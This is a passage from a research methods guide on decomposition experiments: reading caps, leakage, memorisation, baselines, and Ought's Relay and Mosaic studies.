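| Reading cap | Note length | Nodes at each level, from the bottom | Total nodes | Characters read at the root |
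|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 400 | 100 | 13, 4, 1 | 18 | 400 |
| 200 | 50 | 25, 7, 2, 1 | 35 | 100 |
| 400 | 50 | 13, 2, 1 | 16 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 25, 13, 7, 4, 2, 1 | 52 | 200 |

Halving both caps roughly doubles the number of nodes, but the worker at the root sees only a quarter as much text. Workers also have to preserve each fact through three rounds of note-writing instead of two.

Shorter notes lose qualifications. In the Habakkuk example, a leaf worker could write, "MythBusters built a small pykrete boat but doubted it would work for an aircraft carrier" (89 characters with the full stop). With a limit of 50 characters, the worker might write, "MythBusters built a small boat out of pykrete", which points to the wrong answer. A more practised worker might write, "MythBusters: small boat ok, carrier doubtful" (44 characters), which keeps everything that matters. At this length, the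 result may depend as much on how well workers abbreviate as on whether the question can be split.

Lowering the caps enlarges the tree even more when each worker must also read the question, because the question does not get shorter. A 100-character question increases the original tree from 18 nodes to 26. With both caps halved, it increases the tree from 35 nodes to 102, because each worker then has room for only 100 characters of text or two notes. Experimenters should therefore calculate the tree's size with realistic questions included before choosing a cap.

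*Recursive LM* (2026), a set of slides from Stanford, generalizes this trade-off between the cap and the depth. If each call to a model can hold at most S units of text, one level of sub-calls can handle only tasks of up to about S² steps. With enough levels, such a system can in principle solve any computable problem. The same square appears in the formula above, where a tree of depth 1 covers R²/N characters. These results don't establish whether workers will find the right program or write good notes.

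### Limiting sub-questions and tools

A text cap already limits the number of sub-questions, since a worker who can read 400 characters has room for only four answers of 100. A separate limit on their number makes workers choose the questions that matter most and keeps the tree small. Workers can evade this limit by combining several questions into one, such as "What was it made of, who opposed it, and did a test version float?" The person who receives the combined question then has to split it. Capping the length of each question makes combining them harder.

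Fewer messages can also help when some of them are unreliable. *TodyComm* (2026) tested six language-model agents and limited how many others each could send messages to or receive messages from. When four of the six were adversarial, accuracy was much higher with a limit of one than with no limit, and a limit of two gave a smaller improvement. These agents formed a network that changed during training, so the result may not carry over to a tree in which a parent depends on every answer.

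Tools can make the other limits almost ineffective. Participants in Relay had only ten minutes each, but they had a programming environment, and a program written in ten minutes can carry out millions of steps. Ought wanted this for Project Euler puzzles, but in a reading experiment, a search box would let a worker look for a name in the full text without reading it. The simplest remedy is to count everything a tool returns towards the reading cap and to give the lone worker in the comparison the same tools.

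### Limits for language models

Experimenters can limit a model's *context*, the text it has available when it answers, but they now usually have to do this deliberately. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), the main agent could take in a million tokens, but it still gave narrow tasks to subagents that started with only their own instructions. This was meant to keep earlier mistakes and irrelevant details from affecting later work.

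Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, measured the effect of changing the limit. They split 128,000-token texts into pieces, gave each piece to one worker model and had a manager model combine the replies. These are some of the scores for Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model. The tasks use different scoring methods, so scores are only comparable within a column.

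| Tokens per worker | Questions about a text | Summary | Finding a ranked number | Naming a hidden character |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| 4,000 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 16,000 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| 64,000 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| 128,000, no split | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

A medium piece size worked best for three of the tasks. The exception was naming a character whose name had been removed from a dialogue, which depends on how people talk to one another over a long stretch of text. Smaller pieces only lowered the score on this task. Overlapping neighbouring pieces by 1,000 tokens did not help with it either, and lowered the question-answering score at the best piece size from 0.63 to 0.54.

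The low scores for small pieces could come from workers lacking necessary context when they see only 1,000 tokens, or from the manager having to combine 128 replies instead of 8. Xu and colleagues used a single manager at every size, so the experiment can't fully separate these effects. A tree that also limited what the manager could read would need more levels, as in the 5,000-character example. Newer models handle long texts better, so the best size for them may be different.

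Workers who see only a small piece of the input also need a different question from the original. To find the second-smallest number in a long list, whoever writes the sub-questions has to ask each worker for the two smallest numbers in their part, not just the second-smallest, because the two smallest overall might be in the same part or in different ones. A tight limit on context tests whether the question writer notices this.

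A model can get around a context limit through files. *AgentBaton* (2026) compared passing on the full context with passing on only a log file when one model hands a half-finished task to another. When a cheaper model handed over to a more capable one, the log was generally at least as good and usually cost much less. In the other direction, the full context worked better for two of the three capable models. But the researchers restored the working directory before each handoff, so the new model also received any files the old one had produced. An experiment that allows this does not limit the handoff to the length of the log.

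Reasoning tokens need their own limit, because a model can read a 400-character message and then write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. A low limit makes the model rely on whatever it can work out quickly. The limit only works if output is capped too, since the model can otherwise reason in its reply. Greenblatt's results with models that answered without writing out any reasoning show that some thinking remains outside the experimenter's control even with both limits.

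### How tight to make the limit

If the pilot comparison with lone workers shows that a limit is too loose, the experimenters can lower it until most lone workers fail.

A limit that is too tight is harder to recognise, because the failures it causes look like evidence against decomposition. In the worked case from *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, the tightest limit would rule out the two-step pieces that eventually perform best.

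Very tight limits can still work when someone has already split the task into steps. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had model agents solve Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. Each agent chose one move and saw only what it needed for that move, and several agents voted on every choice. The system made no mistakes. Because the answers were so short, the program could compare the votes exactly, which would be difficult with paragraphs of prose. As in the arithmetic experiments, the agents did not have to work out how to split the task.

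The difficulty of a worker's job depends on how much of the text is relevant as well as on its length. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) identified the facts needed to solve legal, financial, medical and software problems. Across eight models, the success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower when these facts were divided among the members of a team than when one model had them all. It fell by another 19.9 points when the members had to find their facts in the source material. In a payroll tax problem, for example, a member might receive either the fact that George was paid $5,012 or a longer excerpt that mentioned the payment. Two experiments with the same reading cap could therefore differ greatly in difficulty.

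The best approach is to try several limits in a pilot. Xu and colleagues found that testing each size on five documents was usually enough to get close to the best score, although testing on three sometimes led to a poor choice. The main experiment should then use different questions, so that chance success in the pilot does not inflate its result.

Experimenters can also check whether the cap makes success impossible. Xu and colleagues express the share of the ideal score that a system keeps as a product of three factors: the share it could keep with the best possible notes, how well the manager combines those notes, and how closely the real notes match the best ones. If each factor is 0.9, the system keeps about 73% of the ideal score. If the first is 0.5, the system can't keep more than half, even with perfect workers. To estimate the first factor, someone who has read the whole text can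 write the best notes that fit under the cap and give them to a capable reader. If the reader still can't answer the question, the experimenters should loosen the cap before blaming the workers.

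## Keeping the whole problem and prior knowledge away from single workers

*Leakage* occurs when a worker has information the experimenters meant to withhold, whether from the rest of the tree or from prior knowledge. A 400-character reading cap achieves little if the worker has read another 400 characters at a different node or already knows the answer.

Leakage usually makes decomposition look better than it is. If the worker at the top of the Habakkuk tree remembers the *MythBusters* episode, they can choose the right answer whatever the workers below them report. The experimenters then record a success for the tree even though one person answered the question. As a result, they may expect the tree to succeed on questions that no single person can answer, which are the only ones that need a tree.

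### The same worker at several nodes

This kind of leakage is hard to avoid with a small group of participants. In 2019, Ought described a tree with 195 assignments and 22 participants, or about nine assignments each. A judge could read only 650 characters at a node, but one who judged at nine nodes could read 5,850, about the length of a short article.

Even with many recruits, random assignment can give someone more than one node of the same tree. If experimenters randomly assign the 18 nodes of the 5,000-character example among 100 people, the chance of this is about 80%. A scheduler that tracks who has worked on each tree can prevent it with only 18 people, or 72 if four people work on each node.

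Keeping the whole problem from each participant can conflict with training them. Ought wanted a mostly persistent group for its Mosaic sessions, so that participants could become expert at splitting questions. Relay had a larger pool with fewer repeat participants, and its participants tended to need several attempts to get a feel for the work. One solution is to run many trees and give each person a single node in each. With 50 root questions about different texts, 18 people could do 50 nodes apiece without returning to the same tree. The 7 to 10 people in a Mosaic session were too few for this unless the trees were very small.

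Experimenters can test whether repeat visits matter by randomly assigning some nodes to newcomers and others to people who have already worked elsewhere in the tree, then comparing the answers. Asking participants whether they know too much, as Ought did in the movie-review study, is easier but misses anyone who does not notice the connection. In the extreme case, one person does every node. Ought (2018) started with informal trials of this kind and planned group experiments to learn how much harder the work is with "true isolation".

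### Fresh contexts for language models

A language model remembers nothing from an earlier call unless the program supplies it, so a new context can take the place of a new participant. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, used this to study whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers. Their procedure has four steps:

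1. The model receives the original question with its answer options and writes a list of sub-questions, some of which may refer to the answers to others.
2. Each sub-question that does not depend on another goes to the model in a new context, which contains instructions and worked examples but not the original question.
3. The answers return to the first context, where the model inserts them into the remaining sub-questions and edits or drops some. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model signals that it has enough information.
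4. A last new context contains the original question, the options and all the sub-questions with their answers, and the model picks an option.

One question was whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore. Two workers each gave the year one of the bands formed, and neither could see that the bands were being compared.

Only the workers in step 2 are isolated. The model sees the original question both when it writes the sub-questions and when it gives the final answer, so a hint in that question can influence how it words the sub-questions or which answer it chooses. The workers are also all copies of one model, so they share the same knowledge, and they answer from memory because they have no documents to read.

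Radhakrishnan and colleagues measured some of this leakage by adding a user remark that suggested a wrong option. They also inserted mistakes into the reasoning and checked whether the final answer changed. The accuracy figures are averages over four sets of 300 questions.

| Method | Accuracy | Change after a wrong suggestion | Final answers changed by a mistake |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct answer, after seeing examples | 79.7% | −16.6 points | – |
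| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | −21.3 points | 9.6% |
| Sub-questions in one context | 85.6% | −29.1 points | 28.7% |
| Sub-questions in separate contexts | 81.8% | −9.2 points | 33.6% |

Separate contexts removed about two-thirds of the damage from the wrong suggestion. But an inserted mistake left the final answer unchanged in about two-thirds of cases. Some of the mistakes may not have mattered, and the model could correct others because it rewrote all the later steps. The final worker may also have ignored the sub-answers and relied on its own knowledge. To check for this, experimenters can delete all the sub-answers and ask the final worker again. If it nearly always picks the same option, the tree contributes very little.

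Some questions can be broken down so that the last step doesn't reveal the original question. *StrategyQA*, a collection of yes-or-no questions with written decompositions, asks whether the President of Mexico can vote in New Mexico's primaries. The first two steps ask for the citizenship requirement of each role, and the last asks only whether the two answers are the same. A worker can do this last step without being told about the president or the primaries. The final answer then depends only on the messages from the earlier steps and on somebody having written the right last step.

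### Sub-questions that reveal the root question

A worker in a fresh context can still learn about the whole problem from what the parent node writes. If the problem is *StrategyQA*'s "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", a sub-question about when Aristotle lived reveals little, but "Did Aristotle die before the invention of the laptop?" reveals nearly all of it. In factored evaluation, a sub-question can also reveal which answer the parent favours, for example by asking for proof that an argument is weak.

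Capping the length of sub-questions also helps. Experimenters can have another worker, who has not seen the root question, rewrite each sub-question in neutral terms, although each rewrite may change the question's meaning.

The simplest test is to ask workers to guess the root question after they answer their sub-questions. If each worker sees four possible root questions about the same text, one of which is real, they would pick the real one 25% of the time by chance. A rate of 70% would mean that workers can infer a lot from the sub-questions. The false options have to be plausible, or workers could rule them out by topic alone. If the workers are models, a separate copy of the model can do the guessing.

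A correct guess doesn't prove that the leak affected anyone's answer. To measure the effect, experimenters can show the root question to a random half of the workers at the same nodes. If their answers differ noticeably from those of the other half, the question is worth hiding.

### Tree builders who know the answer

The useful questions about Project Habakkuk are obvious to someone who has read the article, who can start by asking whether the *MythBusters* team doubted that the method would work at full scale. A worker without that knowledge would be unlikely to think of this, and might use several nodes to ask about the price of wood pulp. If someone who has read the article builds the tree, its success is therefore poor evidence that workers could have found the answer on their own.

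In the movie-review study, the expert who built each tree had read the review and written the claim. That is acceptable in a test of whether judges can check an expert's argument, but it would be a serious flaw in a test of factored generation or amplification, where deciding how to split the problem is part of the task.

The main safeguard is to write the decomposition before anyone sees the evidence. Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?*, did this for *StrategyQA*. One worker received a term from Wikipedia with a short description and wrote a question about it. A second worker split the question into steps, and others then searched Wikipedia for paragraphs that answered each step.

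Geva and colleagues kept the evidence from the second worker but gave that worker the correct yes-or-no answer and the facts that the question writer had in mind. Experts who reviewed 100 decompositions judged that 89% looked natural for a person who did not know the answer, and that 11% might depend on it. In a stricter design, the second worker would get only the question.

Telling a builder to keep the answer secret is not enough. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, found that ordinary text from a model that holds a secret can carry traces of that secret even when the model never mentions it. Experimenters can test directly for cruder hints by showing one group of workers only the root question and another group the root question plus the sub-questions without their answers. If the second group guesses the final answer more often,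 the sub-questions are giving it away.

### Prior knowledge and memorised text

People bring prior knowledge to an experiment, but they rarely know a document by heart, as some models do. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering two whole novels, *1984* and the first Harry Potter book, almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model. A reading cap can't keep a text from a worker that can recite it. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that memorisation varies greatly between books and between models, so a text that suits an experiment with one model may be useless with another.

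Models have memorised test questions too. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported that all three leading models it tested (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) could reproduce the original fix or exact wording of some tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test. To find such cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question each model over many turns. GPT-5 could see the answers, so OpenAI also had to check that GPT-5 had not leaked them to the model being tested.

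One safeguard is to change the names and wording. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried this on 100 questions from MMLU, the exam collection used in the sandwiching experiment. Across six models, some of them old, average accuracy fell by 5.1 points when the questions were reworded and by 7.0 when they described the main subjects without naming them. Memorisation may explain part of the fall, but an indirect description also makes a question harder for someone who has never seen it. Renaming also doesn't always hide much, since many people would recognise a ship made of ice and wood pulp under any name.

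Invented documents are safer because nobody can have read them, but they tend to be simpler than real ones, and if a model writes them, another copy of it may predict them easily. Real texts published after the model's training data ended avoid this problem, but experimenters need to know that date. In *Reconstruction* (2026), which tests models on recovering the idea of a research paper from its bibliography, the share of papers older than the model's cutoff ranged from 5.1% to 63.3% across models. Experimenters therefore need to check the dates again for every new model. Workers with web access can look up even the newest text.

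*Reconstruction* also compared success on papers from before and after a cutoff date. Seven models in their default set-up did 2.7 points better on the older papers on average, and a multi-agent system did 8.5 points better. If memory is the reason, it helped the multi-agent system more than the single models, which is the bias a decomposition experiment has to avoid. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the gap was concentrated in a few sciences and the older papers may be easier. *LongSocialBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand online discussions, found no consistent advantage for threads from 2008–2018 over threads from early 2026. But the old threads came from Stack Exchange and the new ones from Hacker News, so a difference between the sites could have hidden an effect.

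Experimenters can look for memorisation more directly by changing a fact in the document. If they edit the Habakkuk article so that the *MythBusters* team is confident about a full-sized ship, workers who still report doubts are using their memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) uses a similar method, with passages of about 120 tokens that elaborate on a false claim, and notes that a coherent passage can strongly steer a model towards the answer in the text. A model may therefore follow the altered article but still fill gaps from memory when an article omits the answer. Deleting the crucial passage tests for this, since any answers that remain correct came from somewhere else.

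Other tests ask the model to complete part of the question, and their results need careful interpretation. Reddy and Karmakar hid one of the wrong options in MMLU questions. On average, the models exactly reproduced it 14.2% of the time, which is hard to do without having seen the option before. They also counted a question as memorised if a model could fill in a missing word, but a good reader can often infer the word from the rest of the sentence. A negative result can be equally weak evidence. *KMMMU* (2026), a set of Korean exam questions, gave models the first 35% of a question and found no strong evidence of memorisation, but the models usually did not try to continue the text faithfully.

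### Answers that workers can guess

Workers may be able to answer without the tree or any memory of the subject if the form of the question gives the answer away. Research on multi-hop questions, which are meant to require facts from several places, had this problem well before current language models. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from HotpotQA, a popular collection of such questions. The question asks for the former name of the animal that a certain nature reserve protects. A reader is meant to identify the animal first, but only one of the ten paragraphs supplied is about an animal, and that paragraph contains the former name.

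Min and colleagues removed one of the two necessary paragraphs from 200 such questions and gave them to graduate students. The students scored 82 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, against 87 for people who had all the paragraphs. In a sample of 100 questions, only 27 required more than one step. A model that read each paragraph separately scored 67 on the full set, close to the best systems of the time. It still scored 52 when given only five words of each question, starting from the question word.

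In *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (2020), Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues developed a test that works on any model. They removed one of the two facts needed to answer a question, asked the question, then restored that fact and removed the other. If the more confident of the two answers was correct, the model had not needed to connect the facts. For XLNet, a large model at the time, only about 18 of its 72 F1 points came from questions it could not answer this way.

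More plausible wrong answers help, but the benefit can shrink once a model is retrained. When Min and colleagues chose paragraphs that were likely to mislead their model, its score fell from 67 to 47, but it recovered to 60 after retraining on similar paragraphs. *MuSiQue* (2021) instead builds its questions from single-step ones, joining two when the answer to the first is a name that appears in the second. Geva and colleagues balanced the numbers of yes and no answers and used different question writers for the training and test sets, so that a model could not benefit from learning one writer's habits. They also rejected more than half of the questions written, because most of a group of simple models got them right.

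Trivedi and colleagues' other remedy is to mix in versions of each question that lack a necessary fact, and give credit only to solvers that identify these versions as unanswerable. Experimenters can test a tree the same way. If the tree still answers confidently after they remove an essential passage, it was not using that passage.

### The no-context baseline

The *no-context baseline* tests for several of these routes at once. Workers see the root question and any answer options, but no documents or messages, and guess the answer. This baseline is stricter than the comparison with a lone worker under the experiment's limits, who may read 400 characters of the text. In the movie-review study, Ought's participants guessed correctly for 20 of 51 claims, which is no better than chance, so prior knowledge did not help much with those claims.

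The workers have to guess even when unsure. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) points out that allowing a model to decline to answer can hide what it knows. Some researchers also use the baseline to discard easy questions. *RECON* (2026), a test of memory over long documents, put 1,604 questions to three models without the documents and flagged any that at least two answered correctly.

The same models then cannot provide a fair baseline for the questions that remain. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no and the models guess at random. The filter removes half of the questions, and on the rest the three models' recorded guesses are right only 25% of the time, although a new model guessing at random would still get 50%. The experimenters should therefore measure the baseline again with workers who played no part in the filtering.

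Suppose a tree answers 75 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. If no-context workers get 50 right, the tree adds 25 correct answers. If they get 65 right, it adds only 10, so the same score is much weaker evidence for decomposition.

Subtracting the no-context score is only a rough correction. A no-context score of 65 could mean that the workers know 30 answers and guess the other 70, getting half of those right. If the tree scores 75 and also gets the 30 known answers right, it must get 45 of the other 70 right. It could do that by working out 20 answers and guessing 50, with half of the guesses right. Subtraction would credit it with working out only 10 answers, because guessing would have got half of the 20 right anyway.

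The two totals also don't show which questions each side got right. The tree may have answered the same 65 questions correctly and 10 more, or it may have answered all 35 that the no-context workers missed and gotten 25 wrong that they got right. In the second case, the tree is good at combining information but gets easy questions wrong, and the experimenters would want to know why.

Comparing the results question by question is better. For each question, Trivedi and colleagues take the lower of a model's scores with and without the shortcut as the part that the shortcut could explain. If the tree and the no-context workers both get the same 60 questions right, shortcuts could explain 60 of the tree's 75 correct answers, which leaves 15. The 15 is a cautious estimate, since the tree may have found some of the other 60 answers properly.

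The baseline can also miss knowledge that only helps with sub-questions. For example, a worker may not know whether an ice ship could have worked but may know how strong pykrete is. *Hi-Q* (2026), which describes a decomposition method for multi-hop questions, argues that memory should help all the methods it compares about equally, because they use the same model to read the evidence. That is less certain for a tree, because each sub-question gives the model another chance to remember something. Experimenters can check how much memory helps by running the whole tree without the documents.

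Published results can look different next to this baseline. On *StrategyQA*, a model given the correct Wikipedia paragraphs scored 70.7%, well above the 53.9% for always giving the more common answer. But a similar model that read nothing scored 63.6%, even though the questions had already passed the filter. In the experiment by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, answering in separate contexts scored only 2.1 points higher than answering directly, and 2.3 points lower on OpenBookQA, which consists of elementary science questions. In *LongSocialBench*, 18 models averaged 38.0% on a subset of questions without the discussions, against 43.9% on the full test with them. *LongSocialBench* reports that the question wording alone is insufficient, but the small gap leaves little room to measure a tree's contribution.

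### What isolation costs

Isolation also removes information that workers legitimately need. Radhakrishnan and colleagues' model sometimes wrote sub-questions that nobody could answer without the original question, then asked them again and still got no answer. Accuracy was 3.8 points lower with separate contexts than with a single one. Part of that difference may come from useful context and part from leakage, but we can't tell how much comes from each using the scores alone.

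Ought's movie-review judges had a similar difficulty. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "brats". The full review made it fairly clear that they were older, but the evidence was spread over several passages and hard to fit into a short quotation, so a judge could reason well about the quotations and still be wrong.

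How much withholding context hurts performance depends on the task. In *Handoff Debt* (2026), coding agents that took over unfinished work had solve rates up to 19.4 points higher when they received context as well as the files. In *RobotUse* (2026), a system that gave parts of each robot task to agents with separate contexts succeeded in 54 of 120 attempts, compared with 49 for one agent that kept everything in a single conversation. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the system with separate contexts used only about a fifth as many tokens.

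Experimenters can try to separate useful context from leakage by running the same nodes in three ways. Some workers get only the sub-question, others also get a short background note that defines names and terms, and the rest get the root question as well. If the note restores most of the lost accuracy, the isolated workers lacked ordinary context and the note should become part of the design. If only the root question helps, the workers may be answering it directly, or the sub-questions may be too vague to answer without knowing their purpose. Reading a few dozen answers should usually show which.

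## Recruiting and training human workers

Players in Ought's Relay experiment started 40 programming problems in the autumn of 2018 and solved four. Nobody can say how much of the failure was due to decomposition rather than to who the players were and how little practice they had.

### The Relay experiment

The idea came from Buck Shlegeris, who in 2017 proposed a game called relay programming after reading Paul Christiano's blog posts on amplification. A game master emails a hard programming problem to the first player, who has ten minutes to write an email for the second player. The game continues with fresh players until somebody solves the problem. Shlegeris's example, from Project Euler, was to find the smallest cube for which exactly five arrangements of its digits are cubes. He did not know how to solve it and expected to make little progress in ten minutes, but was 75% confident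 he could solve it in five hours.

Shlegeris imagined that players would keep a list of tasks at the top of the email. The first player might think of a few approaches, add a task to investigate each one, and add another to read the resulting summaries and pursue the best approach. A player could also spend a turn condensing earlier notes. It was unclear how much this would slow people down. Shlegeris guessed that some programming jobs would take less than twice as long in ten-minute pieces, though longer if the previous programmer had a very different style.

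Ben Goldhaber led Ought's version. Players had a shared Google document for notes, a code editor and ten minutes each. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. By the organisers' final count, 103 programmers volunteered, 25 of the 40 problems had chains of more than five people, and the work took 48 hours in total. Ought's December 2018 update has slightly different numbers: 98 users, 281 attempts, about 47 hours, and 25 problems with at least five attempts.

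Many of these chains had little chance of success. The 40 problems got 281 attempts, an average of seven turns or 70 minutes of work each, and fifteen of them got at most 40 minutes. Even without handoffs, one person could need more than 70 minutes to solve a problem.

The individual chains are more informative than the total. One chain solved *Prize Strings* in three attempts, with each player quickly building on the previous one's work. On *A Scoop of Blancmange*, another chain made 13 attempts and ended with an answer that was off by only 0.00000001. Project Euler accepts only the exact answer, so this counts as a failure, just like a chain that made no progress.

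The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on *Pandigital Step Numbers*. They made substantial progress, but one line of code handled the first digit of a number incorrectly, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. It is hard to find one bad line in a large program in ten minutes, especially if strangers wrote it. Long chains are also more likely to contain such a mistake. If each turn had a 5% chance of adding an error that no later player fixed, a chain of seven would have a 70% chance of avoiding one, and a chain of 41 only a 12% chance.

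One player later described opening ten-page documents that listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. A few times, the player needed the whole ten minutes to read the problem and the notes. The player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. In at least one document, players wrote down a plan to use some turns only for organising the notes. An experimenter could test this plan by having every fifth player in half of the chains do nothing but organise the notes.

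### Why Relay is hard to interpret

The four solutions don't show that decomposition made the problems too hard. Most players were new to the game and had not yet learned to prepare the next person's turn rather than make as much progress as they could themselves. Some could not have solved the problems alone. The problems may also have been a poor choice, since finding a bug often requires understanding both the mathematics and the code. Goldhaber also wanted the software to let players hide whatever the next person did not need to see. He later said the experiment had not been particularly informative, because it was unclear whether the problems, the teams or the software were to blame.

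A few extra comparisons would have helped. If every player had first tried a similar problem alone, the organisers would have known who could solve one. They could also have given some of the same problems to a practised team. If that team had done much better than the strangers, inexperience would have been a likely cause.

The organisers were right not to calculate how many times slower Relay was than one person. When a chain fails, the time it used is only a lower limit on the time it needed. The 41-player chain used 410 minutes. If one person would have needed 90, Relay was at least 4.6 times slower on this problem, but it could have been 50 times slower, or the chain might never have finished. An average over the four solved problems would include only those that suited the method. The organisers also lacked careful measurements of people working alone, so they concluded only that Relay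 with inexperienced players was probably less efficient.

### Lasting teams and written strategies

After Relay's first months, Ought switched from strangers to small teams. Team members can agree on how to label their notes and can learn how much to trust one another's code. Ought also suggested that players write tests for each subproblem, which might have exposed the bad line in the 41-player chain.

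Participants in the Mosaic sessions also collected proposed norms in a shared document, but as of December 2018 they did not follow these norms consistently. This affects the measurements too, because two trees with the same official budget can get very different amounts of work if some workers hand back unused time and others use all of it.

At first, Ought relied on people who already knew the research, because it wanted good feedback and was changing the experiment from week to week. Such people need little explanation, but they may want the method to succeed. In 2019, Ought advertised for contractors at $25 an hour and got more applications than it could handle. By October, more than 60 participants were working a total of over 150 hours a week, or about two and a half hours each.

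That was enough time to play the game but apparently not to work out how to play it well. In the 2019 game with honest and malicious experts, Ought had expected good strategies to emerge as people tried to win and got feedback. Participants invented tactics, but many suited only the game's rules and the music reviews they were reading. Ought concluded that a few people needed to spend concentrated time on strategies, and that a background in probability and logic helped. It decided to have its own staff devise the strategies and then test whether participants could carry them out.

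The strategies Ought had collected by then included splitting each expert's answer into separate claims and asking for evidence for each. Another was to ask the experts how the judge should choose between the answers, and then to follow that procedure. Ought did not think any of the strategies was sufficient on its own.

Giving workers a written strategy changes what an experiment tests, because the strategy's author has already done much of the decomposition, as in the arithmetic experiments. This is acceptable if later systems would use the same strategy. If the experiment is meant to inform amplification, the experimenters should also try the strategy on types of question that its author had not seen.

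### Evidence from crowd work

Relay's players had to divide each problem themselves. Aghayi and LaToza, in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming*, tested an arrangement in which the researchers did much of the dividing beforehand. They randomly assigned 28 developers to two groups, and both groups worked on part of an online shop in four-hour sessions. Fourteen worked alone with ordinary programming tools. The others formed two teams of seven and worked on *microtasks* limited to 15 minutes each. For each microtask, a developer saw a single function and its description, chose a missing behaviour, and wrote a test and the code for it. Teammates then reviewed the work.

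| | Working alone | Microtasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Time to first line of code | 52 min | 39 min |
| Time to first finished task | 164 min | 44 min |
| Correct behaviours per session, out of 39 | 5.3 | 29.5 |
| Correct behaviours per developer-hour | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The microtask group finished its first tasks sooner partly because they were smaller, averaging seven lines of code compared with 51. Output per developer-hour is a better measure of how much dividing the work slows it down. It fell by 20–25%, depending on the rounding, far less than the roughly twelvefold slowdown that Ought estimated for SAT questions.

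Reviews and tests probably helped. Reviewers rejected 89 of the 224 contributions they examined, and only 54% of the code that developers submitted in microtasks remained at the end of the session. Relay had no regular review, so a bad line could pass from player to player.

The comparison leaves out the time spent preparing the microtasks. In another project, a designer and an engineer spent two weeks preparing work that then took six people four weeks. That is one hour of preparation for every six hours of microtasks, although some of the preparation was design work that any project would need. The team results also come from only two teams. However, the microtask group had never used its software and spent 13 minutes learning it, so experienced teams might do better.

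Dividing a job among workers sometimes seems to make the work worse. For *QASC*, Khot, Clark and colleagues (2020) wanted science questions that require two facts. For example, pesticides cause pollution and air pollution harms animals, so pesticides can harm animals. The whole job seemed overwhelming for one crowd worker, so some workers wrote the questions and correct answers while others added wrong answers meant to fool two computer programs. Both groups did poor work. The researchers thought the second group did not share the first group's mindset, because its wrong answers were too far from the subject.

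They then gave each worker the whole job and got submissions of consistent quality. But they also added many examples and automatic checks that gave instant feedback, so combining the tasks may explain only part of the improvement. Practice may have helped too, since just 62 people wrote all 11,021 questions, an average of 178 each.

Other evidence favours smaller tasks. In *Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback* (2025), crowd workers were right 55% of the time when they chose among all the categories for app reviews at once, and considerably more often when the researchers split the job into two steps. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a survey, reports that simpler tasks take longer but lead to better work.

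These results are compatible if success depends on how much a worker needs to know about the previous worker's thinking. A worker can put an app review into a narrower category by reading the review and the list of categories. Writing a tempting wrong answer also requires knowing what the question's author had in mind, which a worker may not be able to learn from a short message.

### Practice that looks like an effect of depth

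Workers often improve while experimenters are measuring them. Suppose that a group answers 50% of root questions correctly in its first session, 58% in its second and 62% in its third, whatever the depth of the tree. If the experimenters test depth 0 first, then depth 1 and then depth 2, depth will seem to help even though it has no effect. If they test the depths in the opposite order, depth will seem to do harm. Practice can also distort a comparison between an old method and a new one.

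One remedy is to *counterbalance* the order, so that every depth appears equally often in every session.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
| Group B | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 0 |
| Group C | Depth 2 | Depth 0 | Depth 1 |

In this example, the average for every depth is 57%, which correctly shows no effect. Counterbalancing can still mislead if what workers learn depends on the depth they start at. Those who begin with deep trees may learn to write precise messages and then do unusually well at depth 1, while those who begin at depth 0 have no messages to practise on. Experimenters can check for this by comparing only the first sessions, but they lose two-thirds of their data. With enough people, they can more simply assign each person at random to a single depth.

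*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared debates, about stories that only the debaters had read, with *consultancies*, in which the judge heard from a single person who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. But the researchers could not fully control the order of the two conditions. Debates began in February 2023 and consultancies only in June, and the group of participants changed in between.

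It isn't obvious which method this helped. By June the judges had more practice, which should have raised their accuracy in consultancies, but so did the people who tried to mislead them, which should have lowered it. Michael and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report partial checks for it.

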